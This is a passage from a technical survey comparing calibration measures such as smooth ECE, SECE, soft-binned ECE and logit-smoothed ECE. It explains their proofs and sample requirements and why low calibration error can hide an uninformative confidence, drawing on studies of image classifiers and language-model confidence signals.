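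This argument holds however the confidences are distributed and however much accuracy varies between them, so the oracle and the constant estimator from the earlier comparison both score zero. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) lists the good score for constant predictions among the drawbacks of the measure. Conversely, a smooth ECE of zero implies perfect calibration, by the lower bound proved below.

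### The diagram smooths outcomes instead

The smoothed reliability diagram plots estimated accuracy against confidence. The estimate at each confidence t is the average outcome of nearby answers, weighted by the same bell curve with the same bandwidth σ*. The thickness of the line at t shows how many answers have confidences near t.

The score and the diagram smooth different quantities because smoothing outcomes for both would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster a positive score. Suppose a forecaster gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Her smoothed outcome is 0.5 at every t, while the diagonal is at t, so the two differ everywhere except at 0.5. Her score would be the average difference, about 0.8σ, and more smoothing would increase it.

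Smoothing residuals for both smooth ECE and the reliability diagram could push the diagram's curve above 1, the highest possible accuracy. The curve would be the smoothed residual added back to the confidence t. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is always right, the smoothed residual is 0.1 at every t, so the curve would reach 1.05 at t = 0.95.

The diagram and the score use different quantities, so the score is not exactly the average distance between the curve and the diagonal. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the score and this distance differ by at most 0.8σ, where σ is the bandwidth. At σ*, the score equals the bandwidth, so the distance is between 0.2 and 1.8 times the score.

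The two worked examples cover a good part of that range. The coin-flip model produces a flat line at 0.70, whose average distance from the diagonal is 0.086, while its smooth ECE is 0.063. The two questions produce a curve that rises from 0.37 at t = 0.4 to 0.63 at t = 0.6. This curve almost follows the diagonal, with an average distance of 0.013, but the smooth ECE is 0.062. Binned ECE exactly equals the average distance in its own diagram. The inventors of smooth ECE admired this property, but smooth ECE has it only up to a constant factor. The smooth diagram is a good guide to where a model is over- or underconfident, but smooth ECE itself has to be calculated separately.

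### Bounds in terms of the distance from calibration

The main theorem relates smooth ECE to the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them calibrated:

½ × dCE ≤ smECE ≤ 2 × √dCE

The theorem uses the lower distance to calibration, which depends only on the pairs of confidence and outcome. It shows that smooth ECE is a consistent calibration measure, because smooth ECE is at least a constant times this distance and at most a constant times its square root.

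To prove the left-hand inequality, we repair the model in two steps and measure how far the confidences move. The first step adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each confidence and folds any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. The second step replaces each noisy value with the accuracy of all the answers that share it. The result is calibrated because each new confidence equals the accuracy of its group.

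The accuracy of a group is its average original confidence plus its average residual. Averaged over all the groups, the size of the second part is exactly smECE(σ), since adding noise to a confidence does the same as spreading its residual with a bell curve. The first part differs from an answer's own original confidence by at most σ on average, because the noise only brings together answers whose confidences were about that close. Hence

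dCE ≤ smECE(σ) + σ

At σ* both terms on the right are equal to smECE, so the distance is at most twice the score.

The right-hand inequality starts from the other end, with the nearest calibrated predictor g. Its smoothed residual is zero everywhere. Changing its confidences from g to f has two effects. Each residual changes by |f − g|, which adds at most dCE to the area. Each bell curve also shifts sideways by |f − g|, and the area between the old curve and the new one is at most |f − g|/σ, which adds at most dCE/σ. Therefore

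smECE(σ) ≤ (1 + 1/σ) × dCE

Substituting σ* into this inequality and multiplying both sides by σ* gives σ*² ≤ (σ* + 1) × dCE. Since σ* is at most 1, this implies σ* ≤ √(2 × dCE), a slightly tighter bound than the theorem requires.

The square root in the upper bound is unavoidable for this measure. In the two-question example, the distance is about ε and smooth ECE is about 0.63 × √ε, so no higher power of the distance could bound smooth ECE from above. This makes it hard to convert a score into a distance. A smooth ECE of 0.05 guarantees that some repair changes the confidences by no more than 0.10 on average, but in the two-question example the distance at that score is only about 0.006.

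The theorem explains why the two worked examples get nearly the same score, even though their exact ECEs are 0.49 and 0.08. The lower distance is about 0.01 in both. For the coin-flip model, that is the distance in the most favourable case, where each answer was certain to be right or wrong.

The two intermediate inequalities still apply when the bandwidth is fixed in advance. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the score is at most 21 times the distance, and the distance is at most the score plus 0.05, so a score near zero no longer rules out a distance of up to 0.05.

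The definition so far treats a change from 0.50 to 0.51 as equal to a change from 0.001 to 0.011. For rare events the second change is far more serious, and log loss penalises it more heavily. Błasiok and Nakkiran therefore extend the definition to other ways of measuring the difference between two probabilities. One version converts each confidence f to its log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), and smooths on that scale. They prove similar bounds for this version and show that it is also a consistent measure in the ordinary sense.

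### How many answers the estimate needs

In practice, we compute smooth ECE from a sample of n answers. Let σ₀ be the smallest bandwidth of interest and τ the error we can tolerate. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that if n is at least a constant times 1/(σ₀τ²), then with probability at least 2/3, the sample value of smECE(σ) is within τ of the population value for every bandwidth σ ≥ σ₀. In that case, if the population's smooth ECE is above σ₀, the sample's smooth ECE is also within τ of it. Taking the median of the estimates from enough independent samples brings the probability as close to 1 as we like.

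The proof treats each answer's spread-out residual as a random curve. A bell curve with an area of 1 and a width of about σ₀ has a height of about 1/σ₀, which limits how much the curves can vary. Averaging n of them leaves a random error whose area is typically at most of order 1/√(σ₀n). The same bound holds for larger bandwidths because further smoothing cannot increase the area of the error.

This has the same form as the √(K/n) limit on the noise in binned ECE, with 1/σ₀ in place of the number of bins, K. In this sense, a bandwidth of 0.05 corresponds to about twenty bins. No guarantee of this kind exists for exact ECE, which corresponds to a bandwidth of zero.

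Lower scores take more answers to estimate with the same relative accuracy. Halving the score halves the bandwidth, and τ must also be halved, so the theorem requires eight times as many answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem implies that the sample score shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of n. If such a model's confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a calculation like the earlier one for bins gives an expected smooth ECE of about 0.03 with 1,000 answers and 0.003 with a million. Calibrated predictors provably score zero on the population, but a finite sample will nearly always give a positive score.

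### What the paper's demonstrations show

Błasiok and Nakkiran tested continuity directly by generating nearly calibrated predictions, then raising the prediction for each positive case and lowering it for each negative case. No prediction moved by more than 0.05. With 20 bins, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.31 because, as in the two-question example, the shifts moved positive and negative cases into separate bins. Smooth ECE stayed nearly constant, as the theory predicts.

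The other demonstrations compare the smoothed diagram with a binned one on four data sets:

| Data | Size | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with a ResNet image network | 50,000 images | Whether its top answer among 1,000 classes is right |
| Solar flares, with the DAFFS forecasting model | 731 days | Whether a flare of class C1.0 or above will occur |
| Rain in Tampere, Finland, in 2003 | 346 days | Whether more than 0.2 mm will fall in 24 hours |
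| Synthetic data | 1,000 cases | Outcomes with a known true accuracy at each confidence |

Błasiok and Nakkiran used cross-validation to make the comparison fair to binning, choosing for each data set the number of bins that best predicted held-out outcomes. In the synthetic data, the true accuracy rises and falls as confidence increases, so a method that assumes a steady rise would get the curve wrong.

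These comparisons show that the method runs on samples of a few hundred to 50,000 points and draws plausible curves, but they are weak evidence that smooth ECE is more accurate. For the three real data sets, nobody knows the true accuracy at each confidence, so neither diagram can be checked against it. The bands around the curves come from recomputing the curves on resampled data. Błasiok and Nakkiran warn that the bands show how sensitive the estimate is to resampling and are not confidence intervals for the true curve.

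They also name a limitation of smoothing, which is unnecessary when a predictor uses a small, known set of values, because each value can have its own bin. The Finnish forecasters, for example, used only multiples of 10%. The coin-flip model is another such case. Grouping its answers by their two confidence values gives the exact ECE of 0.08, while smoothing lowers it to 0.063.

### Other measures with similar names

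At least three other measures have names that are easy to confuse with smooth ECE, and the differences matter for anyone comparing published scores.

The measure closest in name to smooth ECE is SECE, which also stands for "smooth expected calibration error". In *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, Wang and Golebiowski (2023) designed it to change smoothly with a network's parameters, so that training could reduce it step by step. They used it to train a small auxiliary network that adjusts the main network's loss function for each example. SECE estimates the accuracy around each answer as a weighted average of nearby outcomes, subtracts the answer's confidence, and averages the absolute differences. According to Lane, Wang and Golebiowski chose its bandwidth of 0.01 by trying a grid of values.

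SECE uses a bandwidth that does not depend on the error. It also smooths outcomes, so a calibrated model can score above zero. For example, if a model gives half of its answers with confidence 0.5 and the other half with confidence 0.9, and its accuracy in each half equals its confidence, a bandwidth of 0.2 gives an SECE of 0.048. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.01 removes this effect, but also removes most of the protection against jumps.

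Soft-binned ECE keeps the bins but removes their hard edges. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues let each answer belong partly to every bin, with a share that falls off with the squared distance from the bin's centre. A temperature setting controls how quickly it falls. They again designed the measure for training, because a small change in confidence within an ordinary bin doesn't change the bin assignment and so gives a network no useful signal about how to adjust its parameters. They added the soft version to the training loss and also used it to choose the temperature in temperature scaling, which is separate from the softening temperature. As the softening temperature approaches zero, the measure becomes binned ECE again, including the cancellation of opposite errors within a bin.

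The smooth calibration error, defined in the previous section, is the oldest of the three and uses no kernel or bandwidth. Błasiok and Nakkiran use its original name, weak calibration error, to distinguish it from their own measure, smooth ECE, but other authors have kept the newer name. For example, *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) is about the smooth calibration error, not smooth ECE.

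The two worked examples show how much the four can differ. The soft-binned values use 15 bins, a temperature of 0.01 and absolute gaps.

| Measure | What sets the amount of smoothing | Two questions, 0.49 and 0.51 | Coin-flip model, 0.62 and 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ECE (smECE) | The score itself | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| SECE | A tuned bandwidth, here 0.01 | 0.371 | 0.080 |
| Soft-binned ECE | The number of bins and a temperature | 0.051 | 0.056 |
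| Smooth calibration error | A limit on how fast the weights can change | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Lowering the temperature of the soft bins to 0.0001 changes their two scores to 0 and 0.08, the same as for 15 ordinary bins. The smooth calibration error is about a tenth of smooth ECE in both columns because it follows the distance, while smooth ECE is closer to the square root of the distance here. A value of 0.01 would therefore be a much better result for smooth ECE than for the smooth calibration error.

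## Whether smooth ECE exposes an uninformative confidence, and which measures do

Smooth ECE does not expose an uninformative confidence that is calibrated, because it is zero for every calibrated predictor, including one that assigns every answer the base rate. Several groups have measured how this affects comparisons between real models, and their experiments also show which other scores change when the confidence becomes uninformative.

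### Replacing every confidence with the average

Chidambaram and Ge turned the constant estimator into a method called mean-replacement recalibration. It measures a model's accuracy on held-out data and uses that accuracy as the confidence for every new answer, without changing the answers. They tested it on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, which sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They used 10,000 images to fit each recalibration method and 40,000 to test it. The Brier score here is the original version, which sums over all the classes.

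| Confidences | Accuracy | Binned ECE, 15 bins | Smooth ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Recalibration by binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.040 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

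Mean replacement has by far the lowest calibration error, whether binned or smooth, and the worst Brier score. The two calibration errors agree because, when the confidence is constant, both reduce to the gap between that confidence and the accuracy. The remaining 0.0018 is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of images. Several other pretrained image models gave similar results.

A reader who saw only accuracy and ECE would pick mean replacement as the best method in the table. Chidambaram and Ge point out that many influential papers report little else. Guo and colleagues (2017), for example, put their log-loss results in an appendix.

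However, the jump in log loss overstates the damage to the confidence. Mean replacement also needs probabilities for the other 999 classes, and Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining 0.149 equally among them. When the model is wrong, the true class has a probability of only 0.00015, so the log loss for that example is 8.8. This even split accounts for about 1.03 of the total log loss of 1.45. If we score only whether the top answer was right, the constant confidence has a log loss of 0.42. The original model's 0.65 also covers all 1,000 classes, so comparing it with 1.45 shows that the whole forecast got worse, but not how much information the confidence lost.

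### Averaging never makes calibration look worse

Mean replacement changes every confidence in a sample to the sample's average confidence. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that this never raises ECE, the smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration, whatever the original confidences and outcomes. Mean replacement never raises smooth ECE either, because smooth ECE is never below the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and equals that gap when the confidence is constant.

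An honest forecaster can therefore have a higher ECE than one who hides what she knows. In an example from the same paper, each event has a different true chance between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these chances exactly never repeats a value, so her ECE, computed value by value, is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.013 over 1,000 events.

Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure that removes this incentive, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point, adds up the residuals on each side, squares the two totals, and divides their sum by the square of the number of answers, n. The score is the average over all possible cuts. For a forecaster who reports the true probabilities p, the expected score is

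Σ p(1 − p) / n²

No other forecast has a lower expected score. But the new measure hardly detects a lack of information either. For a calibrated predictor, the expression above equals the expected Brier score divided by n. With 1,000 answers, the constant, two-level and oracle estimators from the earlier comparison would average 0.00021, 0.00017 and 0. These averages rank the estimators correctly, but the constant estimator's score typically varies by about 0.0003 from test to test, which is more than the differences between the three averages. As n grows, all three scores go to zero.

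### Low calibration error and low utility in tool calls

A tool call is an instruction that a language model writes for another program, such as a request for a weather forecast. A wrong call may be harmless or may delete someone's files, so it helps to know how likely a call is to be right. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) trained confidence estimators on 1,500 calls to 50 programming interfaces and tested them on another 750.

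The raw confidence was the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of the call. Kernel recalibration replaced it with the average accuracy of training calls with similar raw confidence, using the same smoothing procedure as smooth ECE. A third estimator, a random forest that combines many decision trees, used the raw confidence and a comparison of the finished call with the preliminary versions that the model's earlier layers would have produced.

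The study then let each estimator decide which calls to make. A right call earned 1 point, no call earned nothing, and a wrong call lost 1/9, 1 or 9 points, depending on the risk. These were the results for Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with the last column averaging over all levels of risk:

| Estimator | Smooth ECE | Utility, low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
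| Raw confidence | 0.312 | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 | −0.458 |
| Kernel recalibration | 0.027 | 0.233 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| Random forest | 0.041 | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

Kernel recalibration had a lower smooth ECE than the random forest but was less useful. At medium and high risk it scored zero, the same as never making a call. Its average score of 0.057 is close to that of a constant confidence. The low-risk results suggest that about 31% of the calls were right. At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.31 would average about 0.054, and an oracle would average 0.31.

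The difference in average utility was statistically significant but the difference in smooth ECE was not, so this is not evidence that better calibration made the decisions worse. With two 8-billion-parameter models, the two estimators had nearly equal smooth ECEs (0.039 and 0.040 for the first model, 0.032 for both on the second), while the random forest again had higher average utility, at 0.144 against 0.118 for the first model and 0.104 against 0.063 for the second. Kernel recalibration also had a built-in advantage on smooth ECE because it used the same procedure as the metric.

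In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) later removed the information gradually. They trained random forests on the internal activations of several language models to predict whether the models' tool calls were right, and mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the activations in both the training and test data. The utility score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and an oracle scores 1.

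| Input to the random forest | Smooth ECE | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.05 | 0.873 |
| 25% noise | 0.06 | 0.867 |
| 50% noise | 0.06 | 0.850 |
| 75% noise | 0.05 | 0.814 |
| Only noise | 0.05 | 0.778 |
| None, base rate for every call | 0.001 | 0.777 |

Smooth ECE stayed between 0.05 and 0.06 while the utility score fell to the base rate. The constant estimator in the last row had the lowest smooth ECE. In the main comparison on the same task, kernel recalibration had a smooth ECE of 0.02 and a utility score of 0.78, so it too was hardly more useful than a constant.

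### The hedged oracle, and an objection

The 2026 paper also compares four imaginary estimators for a model that gets half of its answers right. The oracle gives right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. A hedged oracle gives them 0.75 and 0.25. A base-rate estimator gives every answer 0.5, and a noisy version draws a random number between 0.25 and 0.75 for each answer. Their scores with unlimited data are as follows, with the Brier score now covering only whether each answer was right:

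| Estimator | Exact ECE | Smooth ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged oracle | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Noisy base rate | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

ECE and smooth ECE both rank the hedged oracle last, although it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. They also give the oracle and the base-rate estimator the same score. Subramani and colleagues (2026) conclude that both fail as measures of how far to trust an estimator.

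But the hedged oracle is miscalibrated. Every answer it gives 0.75 is right, so its confidence there should be 1, and every answer it gives 0.25 is wrong, so its confidence there should be 0. The base-rate estimator is calibrated, because its confidence equals the fraction of its answers that are right. ECE therefore ranks the four correctly by calibration, but that ranking does not measure how useful they are.

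This objection is correct, and it matters in practice. Suppose a user accepts only answers with a confidence above 0.9. She rejects everything from both the hedged oracle and the base-rate estimator, so the hedged oracle's perfect separation doesn't help her until someone recalibrates it. A small held-out sample would be enough for that, since recalibration only has to map 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0. No recalibration can help the base-rate estimator, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Recalibration may therefore easily repair an estimator with a high ECE but be unable to repair a fault in one with an ECE of zero.

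### What language models say about their own confidence

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* audits five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. It shows the same divergence with a confidence that varies. The table gives fuller results for the 842 questions discussed earlier. The last row is calculated from the accuracy of 28% and is included for comparison.

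| Confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Constant at the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence still has the best ECE with 15 bins, but it has half the resolution of sampling agreement and the worst Brier score of the three signals. After recalibration, it stayed close to the base rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.5. Agreement is the most informative signal, but it takes about ten times as much computation because the model must answer each question ten times.

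The lead on ECE is fragile. On larger test sets, which differed between the three signals, the ECEs ranged only from 0.036 to 0.043, and chance could explain that spread. The resolutions also need some caution, because the audit recalibrated each signal separately for each model and task. Part of the pooled resolution therefore reflects the difference between easy and hard tasks, which does not help anyone choose between two answers from the same model to similar questions.

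In another comparison, the best-calibrated signal was also the most informative. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a larger Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions. Agreement among 16 answers had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825, while stated confidence had an error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559. Neither signal had been recalibrated, and nearly all the stated confidences were close to 1. Recalibration removes that kind of overconfidence from every signal, informative or not, so a low ECE afterwards is weak evidence that a signal is informative.

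Matta and colleagues also checked whether confidences are logically consistent. A model should not be more confident in its answer to a two-step question than in its answer to the second step when given the answer to the first. Agreement broke this rule on 31% of questions, while stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%. But a confidence that is almost always 1 can rarely break the rule, and a constant confidence never does, so consistency tests do not expose an uninformative confidence either.

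### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and log loss do expose an uninformative confidence. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, under these scores and others in the same mathematical family, the constant predictor has the worst expected score of all fully calibrated predictors. They recommend choosing a score from this family and then reporting the calibration error it contains, which for the Brier score is the reliability term. ECE, which averages absolute gaps, is not part of any score in this family.

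A Brier score is hard to interpret without the score of a constant confidence at the base rate. This baseline score equals the uncertainty term, and in the Qwen2.5 audit it was 0.202. Stated confidence improved on it by 15%, the probe by 25% and sampling agreement by 28%. Other simple baselines can be harder to beat. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents' stated confidence during long tasks with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. The agents' confidence did not consistently beat that baseline.

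We also can't tell from a poor Brier score alone what is wrong with a confidence. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 1 and the other half 0, but 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are right. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a constant confidence of 0.5. The model's confidence is informative but too extreme, while the constant has no information about which answers are right. Recalibrating the model's confidence to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers its score to 0.1875, but no recalibration improves the constant. To tell the two cases apart, we need to look at the reliability and resolution terms separately, which brings back the problem of estimating accuracy at each confidence.

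Another drawback of log loss is that it can be infinite. In the vision-transformer test, it was infinite for isotonic regression and recalibration by binning, so both ranked below mean replacement by log loss but above it by Brier score.

With many classes, one also has to choose between scoring all the probabilities and scoring only the top one, which Chidambaram and Ge warn against. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is always wrong and gives its answer a probability of 0.002. Its Brier score is a nearly perfect 0.000004 when computed from that probability alone, but about 1 when computed from all the classes. The warning matters when the models being compared give different answers. When several confidence estimators are applied to the same answers, none can get a better score through worse answers.

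### Calibration-sharpness diagrams

Chidambaram and Ge also added the missing information to the reliability diagram. Their calibration-sharpness diagram plots accuracy against confidence as usual, with a band around the curve. The band's width at each confidence is the average loss there minus the part due to miscalibration, so a wide band means a lot of uncertainty would remain even after perfect recalibration. The diagram also shows how many answers have each confidence.

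If we use the Brier score to score only whether an answer is right, the band at accuracy a has width a(1 − a). The constant estimator at 0.7 is a single point with a band of width 0.21. The two-level estimator has a band of width 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, which averages 0.17. The oracle has no band. The average width equals the Brier score minus its reliability term.

In this simple case, readers could work out everything the band shows from the curve and the number of answers at each confidence. A calibrated confidence of 0.5 always has a wide band, so a wide band there is not a fault in itself. The band is more useful with many classes, where its width also depends on the probabilities of the classes the model did not choose.

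For the vision transformer, an ordinary reliability diagram made recalibration by binning look worse than isotonic regression at confidences around 0.2. The new diagram showed that binning assigned almost no answers a confidence in that range, and that its real weakness was a wider band at other confidences. Mean replacement appeared as one point with a very wide band.

The diagram needs a bandwidth, which Chidambaram and Ge set to 0.05 by hand, and readers have to judge the bands by eye. As with other estimates of accuracy, its curve is hard to estimate where there are few answers.

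### AUROC

A constant confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and AUROC needs no bins, bandwidth or payoffs. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how language models state their confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

A confidence can be informative even when its AUROC is 0.5. If a model's answers at confidence 0.5 are all right, and its answers at 0.2 and 0.8 are all wrong and equal in number, AUROC is 0.5 although the confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. This cannot happen when the confidence is calibrated, because accuracy then rises with confidence. So if the exact ECE is zero and AUROC is 0.5, the confidence is uninformative.

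Recalibration by binning gives all the answers in a bin the same confidence, which can lower AUROC because AUROC depends on the order of the confidences. In the first section's example of a hundred answers, putting all of them in one bin would lower ECE from 0.05 to zero and AUROC from 0.71 to 0.5.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found this trade-off in more than 50 language models. They set tasks with long answers that a program can check piece by piece, such as multiplying matrices, and computed a confidence for each piece from the model's word probabilities. They converted these confidences to the range from 0 to 1 in three ways. Two were smooth rescalings, and the third, binning, replaced each confidence with the accuracy in its bin on separate data, using 5, 10 or 100 bins. Binning gave the lowest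 ECE but reduced AUROC. Amit and colleagues picked the best type of confidence separately for each method and each score, so these two results do not always compare the same type of confidence before and after binning.

They found a similar split when models reasoned before answering. In relative terms, reasoning raised the share of correct pieces by 78% and improved ECE by 61%, but lowered AUROC by 23%. In their statistical analysis, the higher accuracy explained the better ECE, and reasoning made no separate contribution.

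Pooling across responses can inflate AUROC, because a confidence that is high on easy tasks and low on hard ones can score well even if it never distinguishes correct pieces from incorrect ones within a response. Amit and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC within each response, and many models scored only between 0.45 and 0.7 on the smallest pieces.

AUROC does not measure calibration. An estimator that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but anyone who acted on those probabilities would accept nearly all the wrong answers.

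### Expected utility at a decision threshold

If we know how someone will use the confidence, we can score the decisions directly. Let A be what a user gains by accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and B what she gains by rejecting a wrong answer instead of accepting it. If the answer has probability p of being right, accepting it is better by pA − (1 − p)B on average. She should therefore accept it when

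p > τ, where τ = B / (A + B)

The three levels of risk in the tool-calling study correspond to thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The Qwen2.5 audit offered its models a similar choice, with 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and nothing for declining to answer. This sets the threshold at 2/3, so a model that is at least 90% confident should answer. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, they declined to answer 27% of the time.

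Subramani and colleagues (2026) turned this rule into a score called EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". It divides the utility of an estimator's decisions by that of an oracle's, measuring both from the worst possible decisions:

EURO(τ) = [ (1 − τ) × right answers accepted + τ × wrong answers rejected ] / [ (1 − τ) × all right answers + τ × all wrong answers ]

If the hedged oracle has 50 right and 50 wrong answers and the threshold is 0.9, all its confidences are below the threshold and the user rejects every answer. She is correct to reject the 50 wrong answers but accepts none of the right ones, so EURO is (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50)/(0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 50) = 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5 she accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and EURO is 1. The base-rate estimator also scores 0.9 at the higher threshold but only 0.5 at the lower one.

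The utility scores in the noise experiment and the table of four estimators are averages of EURO over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and this average is closely related to the Brier score. On a right answer with confidence p, the user loses 1 − τ at every threshold τ from p upwards, which averages (1 − p)²/2 over the whole range. On a wrong answer, the user loses τ at every threshold below p, which averages p²/2. The average loss is therefore half the Brier score. At 50% accuracy the oracle's utility is the same at every threshold, so average EURO is 1 minus the Brier score, which matches the table of four estimators. At other accuracies, EURO gives some thresholds more weight than others.

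Averaging EURO over all thresholds thus adds little to what the Brier score measures. EURO is more useful at a particular user's threshold, which requires her to put a value on each kind of mistake. She also needs to compare it with the score of a constant confidence, because EURO can be high even when the confidence is uninformative. In summarising scientific papers, all the estimators, including the raw word probabilities, averaged a EURO of 0.92 at thresholds above 2/3. The models did poorly on that task, so rejecting every summary was close to the best policy.

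## Whether smoothed measures are more reliable than binned ECE in practice

The choice between binned ECE and smooth ECE depends on how well each measures miscalibration, since neither detects uninformative confidence scores. Smooth ECE has better theoretical properties, but researchers disagree about whether these matter for real models and whether a small smoothed error protects people who act on the forecasts.

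### The argument from noise

Błasiok and Nakkiran thought that binned ECE stayed in use partly because its diagram is easy to read. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation, arguing that noise in the data and in training keeps real models away from the points where exact ECE jumps.

They first show that exact ECE is continuous at a model if and only if it equals the average gap between the model's confidence on each input and that input's true chance of being right. In the two-question example, a confidence of 0.5 in both answers gives an exact ECE of 0, but each confidence is 0.5 away from the true chance, so a tiny change in confidence can make exact ECE jump. At confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, exact ECE and the average gap are both 0.499, so exact ECE is continuous there. With a finite number of inputs, a jump requires two of them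 to have exactly the same confidence, which would almost never happen if confidences varied at random.

This reassurance fails when inputs vary continuously, because many inputs then share each confidence. An image network usually violates the condition, since most photographs have an unambiguous label while the network's confidence lies between 0 and 1. But the jump occurs only if a change gives each input its own confidence, so that the last decimal places identify the input. Random noise doesn't do this, because it blurs those decimal places.

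Chidambaram and colleagues build this idea into a measure called logit-smoothed ECE (LS-ECE). A logit is a confidence expressed as log-odds. The measure adds random noise to each logit, converts the result back to a confidence f̃, and takes the exact ECE of these noisy confidences:

LS-ECE = E | E[y | f̃] − f̃ |

LS-ECE provably changes continuously with the logits for any distribution of the data. Adding the noise to the logits keeps f̃ between 0 and 1 without folding at the ends. It also smooths confidences less near 0 and 1. Logit noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves a confidence of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a confidence of 0.95 by only about 0.005.

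The estimate takes ten lines of code. The program picks a test answer at random and adds noise to its logit. It estimates the accuracy at the noisy logit by averaging all the outcomes, with the most weight on answers with nearby logits, and records the gap between this accuracy and the noisy confidence. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the gaps. With n answers and noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate's expected error is of order 1/√(nσ), the same rate as for smooth ECE.

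If the noise shrinks as data accumulate, but more slowly than 1/n, the estimate converges to exact ECE. This requires the logits of right answers and of wrong answers to have densities that are continuous almost everywhere. The result is compatible with the earlier one that data cannot bound exact ECE, because the fixed population used there has no such density. The theorem also gives no margin of error for exact ECE at any given sample size. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can provide one without assumptions, even for the squared version of the calibration error.

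Unlike smooth ECE, LS-ECE can be positive for a calibrated model, because the noise changes the confidences but not the outcomes. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.02 when σ is 0.1 and 0.17 when σ is 1.

Chidambaram and colleagues first tested LS-ECE on 1,000 samples from a two-question model with confidences about 0.0001 on either side of 0.5. They varied the number of bins from 1 to 100 and set the noise level σ to one over that number. Binned ECE alternated between about 0 and about 0.5, while LS-ECE stayed near zero except at the largest noise levels. LS-ECE was this stable because even the smallest noise level, 0.01, was ten times the gap between the two logits. With far less noise, it would approach the exact ECE of about 0.5.

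They then compared the measures on pretrained image networks, three on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet. On CIFAR, binned ECE barely changed with the number of bins, LS-ECE stayed close to it, and the same network was best calibrated by both measures at every setting. On ImageNet, binned ECE, LS-ECE and smooth ECE were nearly identical. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the theoretical flaws of ECE may not matter for real models. They add that their evaluation is not comprehensive, and they do not present LS-ECE as better than the alternatives.

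### What the image experiments leave open

The comparison included a single bin, whose score is the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence. If one bin and a hundred bins give almost the same score, the network has hardly any calibration errors of opposite sign to cancel, and nearly every measure under discussion gives about the same score, whatever its bins or bandwidth. The CIFAR results therefore come from models with little error that binning could cancel. Recalibrated models are a harder test, because their remaining errors are more likely to go in both directions.

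The test sets were also large, with 10,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 50,000 for ImageNet. Chance adds little to the score at that size, but it could account for an ECE of up to 0.195 in Khan and Misri's group of 25 questions. Smoothing does not remove the error that chance adds, since a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences still has an expected smooth ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 answers.

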